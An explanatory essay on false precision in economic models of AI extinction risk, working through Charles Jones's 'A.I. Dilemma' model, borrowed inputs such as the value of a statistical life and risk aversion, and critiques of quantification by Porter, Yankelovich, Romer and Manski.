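# False precision and the authority of economic models in debates about AI risk

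## What an economic model of AI risk is, and what false precision means

False precision means stating a result more exactly than knowledge of its inputs and structure allows. A historian who put the population of ancient Rome at 1,027,413 would be falsely precise even if that number happened to be correct. The problem matters in debates about artificial intelligence (AI) because economists have built models that produce exact-looking numbers on subjects nobody knows much about. These include a one-in-three chance of human extinction that it would be "optimal" to accept under certain assumptions, a share of national income worth spending on AI safety, and trillions of dollars at stake in a regulation. Some of these results support developing AI quickly, while others support caution.

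Many of the models deal with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Their equations are mostly short, and a reader who knows what the terms stand for can follow nearly all of them.

### The parts of a model

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), by the Stanford growth economist Charles Jones, is a compact example of an economic model of AI risk. It weighs the benefits of advanced AI against the probability that it kills everyone. In the model, AI might raise growth in consumption per person to 10 percent a year, compared with the roughly 2 percent that the United States has averaged for 150 years. A richer version also lets AI lengthen lives. A modeller can treat the risk of extinction as a yearly rate that accumulates for as long as the AI runs, or as a one-time risk when society switches it on.

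To compare a world of rich people with a world of no people, the modeller needs a utility function, a formula that turns consumption into well-being. Modellers usually give extinction a utility of zero and life today a positive one. The last part of the model is a decision-maker that economists call the social planner, an imaginary, benevolent authority that chooses for everyone. The planner picks the option with the highest expected value, which is calculated by multiplying each outcome's value by its probability and adding the results.

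Write U₀ for the well-being that society can expect without the AI, U₁ for the well-being it can expect with the AI if all goes well, and δ for a one-off chance of extinction. The planner goes ahead when (1 − δ) × U₁ is larger than U₀, so the break-even hazard is

δ* = 1 − U₀ / U₁.

If the world with AI is worth 125 units and the world without it 100, the planner accepts any risk of extinction below 20 percent. The hard part is deciding how many units a richer world is worth. Modellers borrow two quantities from other branches of economics to do this.

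One is the value of a statistical life, the monetary value that regulators infer from what people pay for small reductions in their risk of death. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives an example in *Mortality Risk Valuation*. Suppose that 100,000 people would each pay $100, on average, to lower their risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and the group could expect one fewer death. The value of a statistical life is therefore $10 million, though this is not the price of any particular person's life. Jones uses a figure of about that size for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, which gives $250,000 for each year. Americans each consume around $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. Jones uses that ratio to set the scale of his utility function.

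The borrowed figure is itself rough. EPA guidance from 1983 gave a range of $0.7 million to $12.9 million in 2001 dollars, and the agency now recommends a central value of $7.4 million in 2006 dollars. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. More important for AI, all these values come from choices about small risks. *Rethinking the Value of a Statistical Life*, from Resources for the Future, says these risks are usually around 1 in 10,000, and EPA gives 1 in 1,000 a year as the upper end for its own regulations. A modeller who uses the figure to value a 5 or 30 percent chance that everybody dies at once is applying it far outside the range of risks in the wage data and surveys that produced it.

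The other borrowed quantity is the risk aversion coefficient, written γ (gamma), which sets how fast extra consumption loses value. In the utility function that Jones and many other macroeconomists use, well-being from consumption c is

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1,

where ū is a constant that makes life worth more than death. When a person's consumption doubles, an additional dollar is worth half as much to them as before if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth if γ is 3. Above 1 there is also a ceiling: no amount of consumption can lift utility past ū.

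Raising γ from 1 to 2 can more than halve the break-even hazard, even when the assumed effects of AI stay the same. Suppose AI would either multiply everyone's consumption by ten at once or kill everyone, that consumption would otherwise stay where it is, and that a year of life today is worth six years of consumption, Jones's figure. With γ at 1, utility rises from 6 to about 8.3, and the break-even hazard is 28 percent. With γ at 2, utility rises from 6 to only 6.9, and the break-even hazard is 13 percent. The literature does not settle which γ to use. In *Relative Risk Aversion*, Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025) collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies. After correcting for publication bias, they put the mean at 1 in economics and at 2 to 7 in finance.

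Jones's model also assumes a planner. He points out that this planner treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10 percent chance of extinction, and that many people feel the two should not count alike, which could lower the acceptable risk. *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model*, a forum post on his paper, assumes that society can make a collective decision about AI but calls this "a big if". In practice, companies and governments decide separately, each with its rivals in mind.

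### Four kinds of number

Suppose a headline about AI contains the figure 5 percent. It could be a measurement, a forecast, a conditional result or a tolerable-risk figure.

A measurement describes something observed, such as last year's growth in consumption. It can be wrong because of a bad sample, a faulty instrument or a poor definition, and better data can correct it. Measurements can also mislead by appearing more exact than they are. In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, the econometrician Charles Manski (2018) observes that US agencies publish growth, unemployment and household income as single figures, sometimes with estimates of sampling error but without estimates of other errors.

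A forecast is a claim about what will happen or how likely it is. If it gives a date, people can check it when the date passes. If it gives a probability, one outcome proves little, and a critic needs many similar cases to check whether events given a 5 percent chance happen about one time in twenty. That check isn't possible for p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe, because there is only one case, and after extinction nobody would be left to check the forecast. Dates for the arrival of AI that could do all economically valuable work are easier to test. Each date can look exact on its own, but those listed in *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025, revised April 2026) span two decades: 2027 from two sets of forecasters, 2032 from the forecasting site Metaculus, 2033 and 2040 from two models, and 2047 from a survey of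 AI researchers.

Models produce conditional results, which state what follows if the assumptions hold. For example, if AI brought 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly hazard, a planner with a given γ would run it for a certain number of years. Jones calls the hazard rates he tries "completely made up", and he chose them to show the trade-off. An error in the algebra or the code can refute a conditional result, but events cannot. *'The AI Dilemma'* (Houlden, 2024), a post that extends Jones's model, now carries an August 2025 note that the code behind one table had found local optima instead of global ones. Even a correct result may have no bearing on the world if the world does not meet its conditions.

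A tolerable-risk figure, such as the δ* above, is the probability of catastrophe that the planner in a model would accept for a stated benefit. It is a conditional result, but it deserves its own name because it looks so much like a forecast. A tolerable-risk figure of 5 percent is compatible with an actual risk of 0.01 percent or of 50 percent. The figure would be wrong if the modeller had misjudged the benefit, or if the people whose lives are at stake did not share the values in the utility function, such as how much wealth matters once one is comfortable or how much weight future generations deserve. No test of an AI system could settle whether people share those values. Growiec and Prettner ask the question in both of its usual forms: how much existential risk a planner would tolerate, and how much the planner would pay to avoid it.

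Most misreadings occur when people mistake one of these kinds of number for another. A conditional result becomes a forecast when someone repeats it without the "if". Similarly, if an economist calculates that a hypothetical planner would tolerate a one-in-three chance of extinction, someone who reports that the economist "sees" a one-in-three chance of extinction has mistaken a statement about preferences for one about danger.

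### False precision, error, bias and honest approximation

Manski's main example of false precision comes from US health care legislation rather than AI. In 2017 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, calculated that a health care bill would cut federal deficits by $337 billion over ten years. The CBO acknowledged in its letter that the estimate was uncertain but gave no range. Manski calls this practice "incredible certitude". The economist Alan Auerbach had written in 1996 about a related task, estimating tax revenue, and said that in many cases an analyst could honestly report a number twice or half as large. If the same margin applied to the CBO's estimate, an analyst could have reported anything from about $170 billion to $670 billion.

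The number of decimal places is a poor guide to false precision. Even a round figure like "one in three" is falsely precise if the evidence supports nothing narrower than "somewhere between negligible and very likely". Reporting an equation's output to four decimal places does no harm if the equation's assumptions are stated alongside it.

False precision is different from error, since a falsely precise number may be correct by luck and a wrong one may come with wide, honest margins of uncertainty. In *Probing the Improbable*, a study of how risk estimates fail, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) describe the Mars probe that NASA lost in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric. Stating the uncertainty would not have corrected that mistake or saved the probe.

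Bias is error in a consistent direction. Elminejad and colleagues find that publication bias has pushed reported estimates of γ above the true values. A hundred studies could agree closely and all err in the same direction, and a wider margin around their average would not remove the bias. In a model of AI risk, this bias favours caution, because a higher γ makes extra wealth less worth a gamble.

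Critics who are too severe confuse honest approximation with false precision. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay that compares warnings about AI with those of the engineers before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, answers the complaint that probabilities for AI disaster have no objective basis. It points out that the engineers had no large statistical trials either, and argues that whenever someone has to choose, and doing nothing is one of the choices, they have only rough and contested probabilities from expert judgement to work with. That seems right, and it means that someone who puts a risk at "about 1 percent, and I could be out by a factor of ten" is not being falsely precise. The estimate becomes falsely precise when someone leaves out the margin of error.

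### Uncertainty about inputs and about structure

A forecast might multiply three probabilities: a 0.1 chance that someone builds a dangerously capable AI within some period, a 0.3 chance that people then lose control of it, and a 0.3 chance that the loss of control kills everyone. The product is 0.009, or 0.9 percent. If each input could be three times lower or three times higher, the product could be anywhere from about 0.03 percent to about 24 percent. The highest estimate is more than 700 times the lowest, even though the uncertainty in each input seems modest.

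The estimate reaches either end of the range only if all three inputs are wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and a standard way of combining them gives a range of roughly 0.13 to 6 percent. But independence is a strong assumption when one person chose all three numbers, because the same optimism or pessimism could have shaped each of them. The right single figure may also not be 0.9 percent. If the low, middle and high values of each input are equally likely and the inputs are independent, the average of the product is about 2.7 percent, because the high values raise the average more than the low values reduce it. A planner who maximises expected value should use this average.

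The usual remedy for false precision is sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs to see how far the result moves. It cannot reveal what the model leaves out. Suppose there is a second route to catastrophe, such as a deliberate attack with the help of AI, with a probability of 2 percent. Including it raises the total to about 2.9 percent and the bottom of the range from 0.03 percent to about 2 percent. Varying the original three inputs would not have revealed this error, because it was in the form of the calculation.

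Growth models of AI risk have the same weakness. Jones's simple model has no growth when the AI is off. Houlden let the economy grow at 2 percent a year regardless and spread the hazard over time. In one case, the best period for running the AI fell from 37 years to 15, and in another the planner no longer switched it on. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) reject the assumption in earlier models that stagnation is perfectly safe. If a dangerous technology already exists, standing still is also hazardous, and faster progress may bring safeguards sooner or make society rich enough to pay for them. A 2024 version of the paper adds that acceleration shortens the time spent at each level of technology. On this account, there is no trade-off between consumption and cumulative risk up to some rate of growth. No choice of δ and γ in Jones's equations could produce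 that conclusion, because the equations do not let growth reduce an existing risk of extinction.

Ord and colleagues put the general point into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the proposition that the argument behind the estimate is sound. A calculation supplies only P(X | A), the probability of X given A, whereas the reader wants

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

In their example, a report calculates a risk of one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. They acknowledge that the correction hardly matters for larger probabilities, where it might turn 10 percent into 10.001 percent. But one in a thousand is an optimistic guess at the failure rate of a model of an economy that nobody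 has yet seen. If the failure rate is one in two, a calculated 10 percent means the real probability could be anywhere between 5 and 55 percent, depending on how likely catastrophe is when the argument fails.

More data of the usual kind may not close such a gap. Manski (2026), in *Acceptance speech*, distinguishes statistical imprecision, which disappears in large samples, from weak data and a poor understanding of the setting, which larger samples don't fix. He argues that when the second problem dominates, researchers may be able to give credible bounds on a policy's effects but cannot credibly predict them precisely.

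A model that gives a range as wide as 5 to 55 percent can still be useful, because it can show which assumption most affects the result. Whether the number is also believable has to be judged case by case, by looking at what the model shows, what people claimed for it, and who relied on it.

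## Four explanations of why numbers persuade more than they should

Bad numbers do most of their harm because people often give them more weight than the knowledge behind them justifies. Four writers have explained why, using very different cases. The historian Theodore Porter studied engineers who calculated because others no longer took their word. The sociologist Daniel Yankelovich saw a car company discard the research it could not quantify. The growth economist Paul Romer accused colleagues of making claims in words that their equations did not support. Charles Manski, whose criticism of single-figure statistics came up earlier, collected exact predictions about matters that nobody could know exactly.

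### Numbers in place of distrusted judgement

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), Porter argued that professions often adopt numbers because they are politically weak. He denied that rigorous quantitative decision-making is a sign of a field's maturity, as Surfing Complexity's *Book review* (2024) notes. Officials under suspicion turn to calculation because a rule looks fairer than an opinion. They use numbers as a technology of trust, a way to be believed by people who do not trust personal judgement.

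His main American case was the US Army Corps of Engineers, the military engineers who also plan the country's dams, levees and harbours. His chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis* covers the 1920s to about 1960. Early in the century, people usually accepted the Corps's figures on its authority alone, so it hardly needed a standard way to calculate them. In 1936 Congress allowed federal flood-control projects whose benefits, whoever received them, exceeded the estimated costs. Around 1940 utility companies and railroads, which stood to lose business to public dams and waterways, began to challenge the Corps's numbers.

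The US Army Corps of Engineers could no longer simply announce that a project was worthwhile. It needed a procedure that it could apply to every river the same way and defend to opponents. Porter (2007), in *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem of Distrust*, describes cost-benefit analysis as a practical routine that engineers used before economists took it up. He argues that it spread through the bureaucracy because of political pressure and administrative conflict, and that academic research had little to do with it.

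Experts with a secure position can manage without such routines. *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, highlights Porter's comparison with high-energy physicists, who know in detail how reliable their colleagues are and treat formal safeguards such as refereed publication as secondary. Accountants and public engineers could rarely ask for that kind of trust. Porter said in *The Greatest Number*, an interview in Triple Canopy, that they often lacked the credibility to deviate from the rules. A strict formula protected them, because opponents cannot easily accuse an official who follows it of favouritism. It can also hide who made the decision. *Quantification* (2008), in the International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences, records the critics' complaint that numbers are a way of "making decisions without seeming to decide".

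The Corps could have calculated a dam's benefits accurately even if it did so mainly to protect itself. Readers can recognise a technology of trust by how officials respond when someone challenges a decision. An official who used the number as information can name the other factors that counted and the figure that would have changed the outcome, while one who used it as protection points to the procedure. Another warning sign is a method that becomes more elaborate in response to criticism but adds no knowledge. In a Corps oral history, a veteran of the agency doubted that newer cost-benefit methods gave better answers, but said, "The sophistication makes it appear like we are getting better answers."

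### The McNamara fallacy

Robert McNamara, an executive at Ford and then US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, had a reputation for managing by numbers. Yankelovich described how this can go wrong in a 1971 article for the magazine *Sales Management*, in a passage that Stimpunks' *McNamara Fallacy* reproduces. People first measure whatever is easy to measure. They then disregard the rest, presume it is unimportant, and finally say it doesn't exist, a step Yankelovich called "suicide".

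Writers now usually illustrate the fallacy with the Vietnam War, but Yankelovich also had an example from his own work. According to Sketchplanations' *The McNamara Fallacy*, he shared research with Ford on both the demographics of small-car buyers and what small cars meant to people. When Ford assessed the research, it discarded the material on meanings and kept the figures, which mattered less.

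In Vietnam, US commanders used the number of enemy dead as a measure of progress. The war had no steadily moving front line to follow on a map, and a body count gave them a figure that could rise. It left out public mood, territory and strategic progress (Expert Program Management, 2017). Exact counts or honest margins of error would not have helped much, because the commanders would still have been drawing conclusions about victory from the number of deaths.

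The fallacy is to treat whatever a model leaves out as if it didn't matter. If a model of AI has a utility function that contains only consumption and survival, it gives the same score to a world of prosperous people under a permanent dictatorship and a world of equally prosperous people who are free. Someone who concludes from this that the two worlds are equally good commits the fallacy. Every model leaves things out, and this omission does no harm if the modeller states it and readers weigh freedom for themselves.

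Public administrators face a milder version of the problem. In *Measuring What Matters*, a chapter published by the World Bank, Bridges and Woolcock accept that governments need more and better data but warn that hitting easy-to-measure targets can become a false standard of success. A reader can test for the fallacy by asking what could get much worse while the number stayed the same or improved. In Vietnam, one answer was American support for the war. Someone who cites the number without ever having asked that question is probably using it to judge more than it measures.

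### Mathiness

A model can contain all the right variables and still mislead if its author claims more in words than the equations show. Romer called this mathiness in *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth* (2015). He argued that good theory needs a tight link between words and symbols and another between theory and evidence. Robert Solow's 1956 growth model has both links, because the word "capital" refers to one variable in the equations, and that variable stands for machines and buildings that statisticians record in the national accounts. With mathiness, a word's meaning can shift between the text, the equations and the data.

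The paper grew out of a dispute over how to model ideas. Economists call the design for a mobile phone nonrival because any number of people can use it at once. In price-taking models, firms accept the market price as given, and all their revenue goes to inputs that only one firm can use at a time, such as labour and machines. Romer argued that this leaves nothing to pay for invention. He preferred models in which a firm has some monopoly power over its idea and can profit from it. He claimed that several defenders of price-taking were using mathematics to avoid the issue.

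Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott introduced an input to production called "location". Romer objected that it had no unit of measurement and referred to nothing observable. They assumed that a country's supply of location was proportional to its population, and Romer asked whether a 70-year-old retiree adds as much of it as a 5-year-old. Michele Boldrin and David Levine wrote about "perfectly competitive innovation", but the innovator in their model has to take the price of a new good as given despite starting out as its only supplier.

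Romer's most technical charge concerned a 2014 paper by Robert Lucas, his former thesis adviser, and Benjamin Moll. They assumed that everything anyone will ever know is already known to somebody at the start. Growth then settles at a positive rate, g*. Because the assumption is hard to defend, they offered a second version, in which knowledge has a limit at first and new knowledge arrives at a very low rate, β. They claimed the two versions were "observationally equivalent", meaning no data could distinguish them.

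Romer replied that this depends on the order in which one takes two limits. A simple formula, which is not from either paper, behaves in the same way. Let growth at date T be

g(T) = g* × (1 − e^(−βT)).

Growth approaches g* if β is fixed, however small, and T goes to infinity, but it falls to zero if the date T is fixed and β shrinks to zero. With g* at 2 percent, β at one in a million per year and T at 100 years, growth is 0.0002 percent. Economists have to measure growth at a particular date, so they could easily tell the two versions apart. In Romer's view, Lucas and Moll chose the convenient order of limits and wrote as if the other gave the same answer.

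The word "bounded" had also shifted from its usual meaning. Romer explains in *Freshwater Feedback Part 1* that knowledge in the "bounded" version has an upper limit only at the first instant. Economists sympathetic to the authors told him that the authors had met their obligations because a careful reader could work this out from the mathematics. They added that everybody in economics argues that way.

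Romer wrote in *Mathiness and Academic Identity* that mathematical errors and strange assumptions do not count as mathiness, and that economists should use more mathematics. He also criticised Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman, who were not defending price-taking. They had used the formula that wealth divided by income equals the saving rate divided by the growth rate. If people save 10 percent of income and growth falls from 3 to 1.5 percent, wealth doubles from 3.3 to 6.7 times annual income. But the formula uses saving net of depreciation. If 3 percent of capital wears out each year, people have to raise their gross saving from 18 to 25 percent of gross income to keep the net rate at 10 percent. The algebra is correct, but the phrase "a constant saving rate" hides a large change in behaviour. Romer reported that Piketty and Zucman denied the charge but agreed that the practice he described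 would be wrong.

Lucas's defenders were less willing to accept the premise. Lucas had written in 2009 that putting knowledge into books or machines "does not by itself provide an engine of sustained growth". Romer called this false, because models with a growing variety of machines do produce sustained growth. The macroeconomist David Andolfatto (2015) thought this was a dispute about wording and suggested that "not necessarily" might have settled it. He added that he and Glenn MacDonald had built a price-taking model in which inventors keep part of the return on their ideas, which Romer's argument seemed to rule out. Romer answered in *Why the Mathiness in Lucas (2009) Matters* that the loose sentence mattered because it hid a problem in Lucas's own model. In an exchange that Romer reproduces in *Feynman Integrity*, the economist Luis Garicano defended Lucas as less guilty of mathiness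 than almost all his peers, but conceded that the assumption behind the "bounded" model should have been clearly visible.

Other economists easily redirected the charge of mathiness. Noahpinion's *Paul Romer on mathiness* (2015) argued that mathiness pervades macroeconomic theory, so Romer's targets were hardly special. In Equitable Growth's *The Theory of Growth and Inequality*, Brad DeLong accused Per Krusell and Tony Smith of it, from whom Romer had taken his point about saving. Information Transfer Economics (2015) accused Romer himself, on the grounds that nobody lives in an economy without innovation. That objection is weak, because it was Lucas and Moll who proposed a vanishing rate of new knowledge. Boldrin and Levine have a better defence against any suggestion of concealment, because an early version of their paper, *Perfectly Competitive Innovation* (2002), openly set out to challenge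 the belief that innovation needs monopoly.

Romer's account of motives is the weakest part of his case. He took persistent disagreement as a sign that some participants had abandoned science for academic politics. The political economist Matthew Watson objected that economists may keep disagreeing because people want different economic institutions. Romer's argument about the two limits is much stronger, because anyone can check it without knowing why Lucas and Moll wrote as they did.

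A reader can detect mathiness by replacing the important word in a sentence with the definition of its symbol and checking whether the sentence is still true. In a model of AI risk, "optimal" means "gives the highest value of this utility function under these assumptions". If the conclusion is true only when "optimal" means "what people ought to do", the equations do not support it.

### Incredible certitude

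An author can pass that test and still report a figure far more precisely than anyone could know it. In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*, Manski (2011) starts from the premise that conclusions follow from assumptions plus data. With the same data, an analyst can reach a stronger conclusion only by making stronger assumptions, which are harder to believe. Manski calls this the Law of Decreasing Credibility. He argues that analysts sacrifice credibility anyway because both the public and other scientists reward definite answers. He repeats a story, perhaps apocryphal, that President Lyndon Johnson said "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number" to an economist who had offered him a range.

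Manski's longest example is the health care legislation of 2010. On March 18 the CBO told House Speaker Nancy Pelosi that the bill would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion between 2010 and 2019. As with the 2017 bill, the CBO gave no range for this figure, and newspapers largely reported it as fact. For the following decade the same letter gave only a "broad range", between a quarter and a half of a percent of GDP. On March 19 the CBO's director told another member of Congress that detailed projections for that later decade would not be meaningful, because people's health, their insurance and the way doctors practise could all change. Manski points out that some of those changes could have started soon after the bill passed, so there was no reason to treat only the forecasts beyond ten years as uncertain. He is confident that the director knew the $138 billion figure was rough and felt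 bound by the office's practice. Other institutions do report uncertainty in their forecasts. The Bank of England has published its inflation forecasts with probabilities since 1996.

Manski calls the $138 billion a conventional certitude, a prediction that people generally accept as true although it may not be. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the CBO, reworked the calculation with different assumptions and announced that the same legislation would increase deficits by $562 billion. The two figures were $700 billion apart, and neither came with a range. Manski calls such a pair dueling certitudes. He names four other types:

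- Conflating science and advocacy: an analyst chooses the conclusion first and looks for assumptions that lead to it.
- Wishful extrapolation: an analyst carries a result from one setting to another on a convenient assumption. Drug trials, for example, use volunteers, typically last two or three years even in their longest phase, and may measure cholesterol instead of heart attacks. Regulators then assume that the results hold for ordinary patients.
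- Illogical certitude: an analyst makes an error of reasoning, such as treating the failure to reject a hypothesis as proof of it.
- Media overreach: journalists report research with more confidence than it deserves.

The sign of false precision is a single figure for something nobody has observed, with no indication of which assumption affects it most. If a second expert gives an equally exact but very different figure, the precision is almost certainly false.

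### One study with several faults

Two studies of cocaine policy from the 1990s show that these faults can occur separately. The RAND Corporation built a model of the supply and demand for cocaine and calculated the extra spending needed to cut American consumption by 1 percent. It came to $783 million for control in the producing countries, $366 million for interdiction, $246 million for domestic enforcement and $34 million for treatment. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) studied how cocaine prices moved after operations against traffickers. It concluded that interdiction near the source could achieve the same cut for a few tens of millions of dollars a year.

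Manski chaired the National Research Council committee that reviewed both studies. The committee praised RAND's model as a coherent way to think about the problem and did not accuse RAND of using words that failed to match its math. It objected that plausible changes to the assumptions could overturn the main conclusions, so the exact ranking of policies was a case of incredible certitude. Both studies also measured success by how much cocaine Americans consumed. An official who judged drug policy by that alone, ignoring overdoses or violence in the producing countries, would commit the McNamara fallacy even if RAND's figures were exactly right.

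In Congress, the two studies served as technologies of trust. Lee Brown, who directed national drug policy, cited the RAND study to argue for treatment. William Zeliff, who chaired a House subcommittee, held a hearing on the IDA study and used it to argue for interdiction. Neither man could expect the other side to defer to his judgement, so each turned to a quantitative study.

A minister can quote a model's result to avoid giving reasons for a decision, even when the modeller is honest. Charles Jones explains what the symbols in his model of AI risk stand for and says openly that his hazard rates are made up. This answers the charge of mathiness and most of the charge of incredible certitude, but a minister could still use his result this way.

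### The case for numbers

Even if all four explanations are right, Porter's work gives a reason to hesitate before concluding that officials should calculate less. In *Culture of Objectivity*, Porter (1996) writes that private and tacit knowledge works best within close-knit groups, while explicit and impersonal reasoning suits wider publics. A farmer whose land the Corps wants to flood cannot examine an engineer's intuition, but can ask why the Corps valued the land so low. Officials introduced cost-benefit methods partly to give people like the farmer evidence of fair treatment.

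The calculations seem to have had some effect on what the government built. *The Political Economy of Pork*, a study of proposed Corps projects and the funding recommendations of three institutions, found that efficiency and equity played prominent roles in the choice of projects, although legislators also steered money to favoured ones, which significantly reduced efficiency. But in the Chehalis Basin in Washington State, according to the Cato Institute, cost-benefit analysis failed to end more than a century of conflict over flood control and infrastructure, and even contributed to the deadlock.

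Prose can also mislead, sometimes in ways that are harder to catch. Manski's example of advocacy presented as science is Milton Friedman's 1955 argument for school vouchers, which cites no evidence on how school finance affects education. Friedman answered the objection that private schools would sharpen class divisions by saying it was "not at all clear" that they would. This put the burden of proof on public schools, and their defenders could have given the same answer to the case for vouchers. If Friedman had stated how large an effect on class divisions would defeat his case, critics could have tried to measure whether the effect was that large.

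Romer makes a similar point about Boldrin and Levine. He says that some of their verbal claims were false, and that they would have noticed if they had written out a formal argument. He could identify the problem in Lucas and Moll's paper because they had published their equations. But mathematics exposes a mistake only when somebody reads it closely. In Lucas's 2009 paper, Romer found a proof that required a fraction to be less than 1, while a formula on the same page implied that it was greater than 1. He considered this a slip that anyone who does mathematics can make, but he was worried that colleagues, referees and editors had all missed it.

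## The one-in-three extinction figure: how the model produces it

Charles Jones got the one-in-three figure from a calculation short enough to do by hand. He presented it at a Princeton online seminar in May 2023, issued it that November as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, and published it in 2024 in *American Economic Review: Insights*. The working paper contains two models, which produce similar-looking percentages that mean different things. In the model that produces the one-in-three figure, the planner chooses how long to run a dangerous AI. In the other, the planner decides whether to adopt it at all.

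### How long to run the AI

In the running-time model, consumption grows at a rate g while the AI runs, and humanity faces a yearly extinction hazard δ. (In the break-even formula earlier, δ stood for a one-off chance.) After T years people consume c₀ × e^(gT), where c₀ is today's consumption, and humanity has survived with probability e^(−δT). The planner then switches the AI off, and consumption stays at its new level for ever. Jones also assumes that all the growth and all the danger arrive at the moment the planner picks T. The planner is therefore choosing among gambles in which a larger T brings higher consumption but a lower chance of survival.

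The planner picks the T that makes this product as large as possible:

e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)).

Population size and the discount rate multiply the whole expression, so they don't affect the best T. A planner who cares a great deal about distant generations therefore chooses the same T as one who hardly cares about them.

One more year of AI is worth having as long as

δ × v(c) ≤ g,

where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones starts it at 6. With δ at 1 percent, another year of AI costs 1 percent of six years' consumption, or 0.06, and brings growth worth 0.10, so the planner goes ahead. As people get richer they have more to lose, and an additional dollar matters less to them, so v(c) rises. The planner stops when v(c) equals g/δ.

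With g at 10 percent and δ at 1 percent, the ratio g/δ is 10. Under log utility, and with today's consumption set to 1, v(c) = 6 + log c, using natural logarithms. For v(c) to rise from 6 to 10, log c has to rise by 4, so consumption has to rise by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. For comparison, Jones notes that American GDP per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. At 10 percent growth, a 55-fold rise takes 40 years, and the probability of extinction over those years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 0.33.

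His results for three values of γ and two hazard rates are as follows.

| γ | Consumption multiplies by (δ = 1%) | Years of AI (δ = 1%) | Total extinction risk (δ = 1%) | Result at δ = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 40 | 33% | AI never used |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% | AI never used |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% | AI never used |

At a 2 percent hazard, g/δ is 5. The value of a year of life is already above 5, so the planner never switches the AI on. Jones calls both hazard rates "completely made up".

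The figure drops from 33 percent to 4 percent because v(c) rises quickly as consumption grows. When γ is 2, v(c) = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 once consumption has grown by 57 percent. Growiec and Prettner, using a different model, also find very little tolerance of existential risk when γ is above 1, however much AI speeds up growth.

### Why a safer AI leads to more risk

Jones tried only two hazard rates, but his formula works for any. The figures in the next table, and the others in this part and the next except where a source is named, are fresh arithmetic on his equations and do not appear in his paper. Under log utility the best running time is T = 1/δ − 6/g, and the total risk is

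1 − exp(−(1 − 6δ/g)).

With g at 10 percent, it gives these results.

| Yearly hazard | Years of AI | Consumption multiplies by | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 1.5% | 7 | 1.9 | 10% |
| 1.25% | 20 | 7.4 | 22% |
| 1% | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 0.5% | 140 | 1.2 million | 50% |
| 0.1% | 940 | about 7 × 10⁴⁰ | 61% |

The planner accepts more total risk when the AI is safer in any one year, because the planner responds to a lower hazard by running the AI for much longer. Halving the annual hazard from 1 to 0.5 percent lengthens the run from 40 years to 140, three and a half times as long, so total risk rises.

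The total risk approaches a ceiling of 63 percent as the hazard, δ, approaches zero. Utility after T years is 6 + 0.1T. When T is very large, the 6 hardly matters, and one more year raises utility by a fraction of about 1/T. The planner stops when this gain has fallen to δ, so δ × T is close to 1 and the probability of extinction is close to 1 − e^(−1), or 63 percent.

So one in three is specific to the model's assumptions, not a general limit on the extinction risk someone with log utility would tolerate. The same planner accepts 50 percent with a safer AI and no risk at all with a more dangerous one. The planner in Jones's model stops at 33 percent because another year of growth is no longer worth another year's hazard. If the planner instead had to accept or reject the whole 55-fold gain in a single gamble, winning would raise utility from 6 to 10, and the break-even risk would be 1 −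 6/10, or 40 percent.

Total risk depends only on the ratio g/δ, so faster growth has the same effect as a lower hazard. If AI brought 5 percent growth instead of 10, a 1 percent hazard would be enough for the planner to refuse it.

When γ is 2, by contrast, total risk first rises as the AI becomes safer, peaks at about 5.4 percent when g/δ is 17, and then falls towards zero. If the starting value of life is 6, no combination of growth and hazard rates gives a higher total risk. The low tolerance at γ = 2 is therefore much more robust than the 33 percent at γ = 1, at least to changes in those two rates.

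### Changing the value of life and the utility function

The starting value of 6 is also rough. Jones rounds it down from 6.25, and without the rounding the one-in-three figure becomes 31 percent. The starting value also depends on a $10 million value of a statistical life, which matters more than the rounding. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), which uses the same kind of reasoning to argue for spending on safety, lets this value vary between $5 million and $15 million. As the value rises across that range, the total risk in the log case falls from 50 percent to 6 percent, and at $16 million the planner would never use the AI. The US Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million, near the top of the range.

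The value assigned to extinction, which Jones sets to zero, matters in the same way. Someone who thinks the end of humanity is worse than the deaths of everyone alive could add a penalty for extinction. If the penalty is two years of today's consumption for each year of life lost, the effect is the same as starting v(c) at 8, and the total risk falls to 18 percent. If it is four years, the planner leaves the AI off. People do not reveal the size of such a penalty in any market.

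Small changes to γ have the largest effect. With the rest of Jones's calculation unchanged, a γ of 1.1 lowers the total risk from 33 to 20 percent, and a γ of 1.5 lowers it to 8 percent. At 0.9, expected utility is 10 − 4e^(−0.01T), which keeps rising with T, so the planner never switches the AI off, even though this makes extinction certain in the end. The published estimates that Elminejad and colleagues collected cannot distinguish 0.9 from 1.1.

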